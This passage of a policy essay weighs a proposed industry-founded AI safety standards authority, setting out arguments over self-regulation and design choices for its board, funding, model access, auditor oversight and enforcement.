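The authority's charter could make a charity's departure more damaging to the companies. For example, it might let the authority certify auditors only while public-interest members filled a third of its board seats. If those members all resigned in protest, certification would stop until the companies persuaded others to replace them. The companies could try to recruit friendlier groups, so someone other than the companies would need to choose the replacements.

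### The arguments over self-regulation

The companies' best argument is that a common standard could ease the competitive pressure to release dangerous models. A company that delays such a model on its own may lose customers to a rival that does not, so each has a reason to go ahead even if all would prefer to wait. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a version of this argument in September when he said that companies should coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

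The companies can also argue that they are fast and know the technology. Their engineers have the models, the computing power and experience running the tests. Hassabis wants new tests every few months, a pace that few standards committees could match. The government could have led but could not agree on an order. A private body that starts in January may be more useful than a public one that Congress approves in 2029.

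As with other standards, this is a better argument for letting the companies write tests than for letting them control the board or judge their own models. The argument about competition actually supports a compulsory system, because a voluntary standard lets each member stop complying when waiting becomes expensive.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with the three companies, so it has a commercial reason to object. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses the objection because it would spare many smaller firms the cost of testing. But the founding companies would still set the threshold. They could also write requirements that suit their own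 products, and a large customer might then expect every supplier to meet them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has similar suspicions about the antitrust waiver Amodei requested and warned of "moat digging".

Meta rejects coordination altogether. According to ETV Bharat, its position is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, and that no public or private body should govern them all. Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. That is true of harms to a company's own customers, who can leave, but it is much less convincing for a cyberattack or an epidemic, where most victims would never have bought anything from Meta. Meta did sign the White House accord, which fits its position because each company that signs hires its own auditor and reports to its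 own board.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". The largest gap in the three companies' plan is that it would not cover companies that refuse to join the authority, and binding rules would. International rules would also cover developers who sell nothing in the United States, but governments would have to agree on them first, which could take years. The authority could do useful work in the meantime, but the danger is that legislators would treat its existence as a reason to delay binding rules.

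Others accept an industry body only as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped draft the European code, understood the practical case for a voluntary start, Kahn reports, but asked for a clear plan to make the system mandatory and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Amodei, one of the founders, wrote on 30 November that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and a regulator that can ban a release. If Congress adopted his plan, the authority might become one of several bodies that write technical rules under public supervision, which is close to what Hassabis first proposed.

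### Design choices that would create a forum

A well-designed board helps the authority hold the companies accountable for their models. The authority must also answer to someone for its standards, and a board cannot fully ensure this because it is part of the organisation it governs.

#### Who chooses the board

Independent experts should hold a majority, and the companies should not be able to appoint or remove them. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments. Consumer groups, trade unions and universities could each choose members through their own procedures. These members would probably know less about the models than the companies' engineers do, so they would need their own technical staff.

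#### Who pays

An industry-funded reviewer is most likely to lose its funding when it investigates the industry. In the United States, the Public Oversight Board monitored the accounting profession's self-regulation. In 2000, when the SEC wanted the board to review whether large accounting firms were independent of the companies they audited, the profession's association refused to pay for the work. Two years later, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress made a new body responsible for supervising auditors and protected its funding by law.

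Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies pay for shared testing equipment, while the people who define what "safe" means are funded only from neutral sources. Companies would commit their funding for several years and promise access to their models in the same agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. A trust could hold the money, like the one Meta used in 2019 when it committed $130 million to an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on social media posts. A trust protects a reviewer only until the money runs out, so the authority would need its next payment well before then.

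#### What it can see

The authority should have access to the models companies use internally as well as those they plan to sell, and it needs tests that the developers have not seen. It also needs to learn about incidents from someone other than the company responsible, and auditors and employees could report to it directly. Otherwise, the authority would have to rely on whatever evidence the company chose to provide.

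The authority should publish its findings, its reasons and any dissent from board members. Some results would have to stay secret, because a detailed report on how a model helps to make a weapon would be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details for the government. A customer could see that a model had failed without learning how to misuse it.

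#### Who checks the auditors

Under the reported plan, the three companies would found the authority, which would certify the auditors who check those companies. The companies would also pay the auditors. An auditor who wrote a harsh report could therefore lose both a client and the goodwill of its certifier.

The authority could weaken this circle by assigning auditors to companies, as California's report suggests, and by rechecking a sample of audits itself. Someone outside the circle should check the authority's decisions on certifying auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These reports would give the public an independent opinion even if the authority stayed private, though the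 office could not withdraw an auditor's certificate.

#### What happens after a bad judgement

Without a law, the companies could bind themselves by contract. Each could promise to share its models, to delay a release while the authority finishes its tests and to give a year's notice before leaving. These promises would stop the company in the earlier example from saving $300 million by resigning the day after it failed. Independent arbitrators could settle disputes. The founders could still agree among themselves to weaken the contract, so they would have to give an outsider, such as a public-interest group, the right to enforce it and to block changes. They would also need antitrust advice, because promising to hold products back is legally riskier than sharing a test.

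A contract can't bind Meta or a foreign developer unless they sign it, and it doesn't give the public a way to challenge a weak standard. Such a challenge would require a public agency with the power to review the authority's rules, reject bad ones and withdraw recognition from the authority. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends standards that industry and civil society write together, certified outside auditors, and civil and criminal penalties for serious violations.

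The agency would also need more AI expertise than the SEC has, and some protection from the White House. If a president could order the agency to approve a friendly company's model or reject a critic's, the authority would depend on one politician instead of on industry. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by letting developers and public-interest groups challenge its decisions in court. Letting public-interest groups sue would go beyond the FINRA model, in which brokers can appeal a penalty but customers cannot challenge it as too light.
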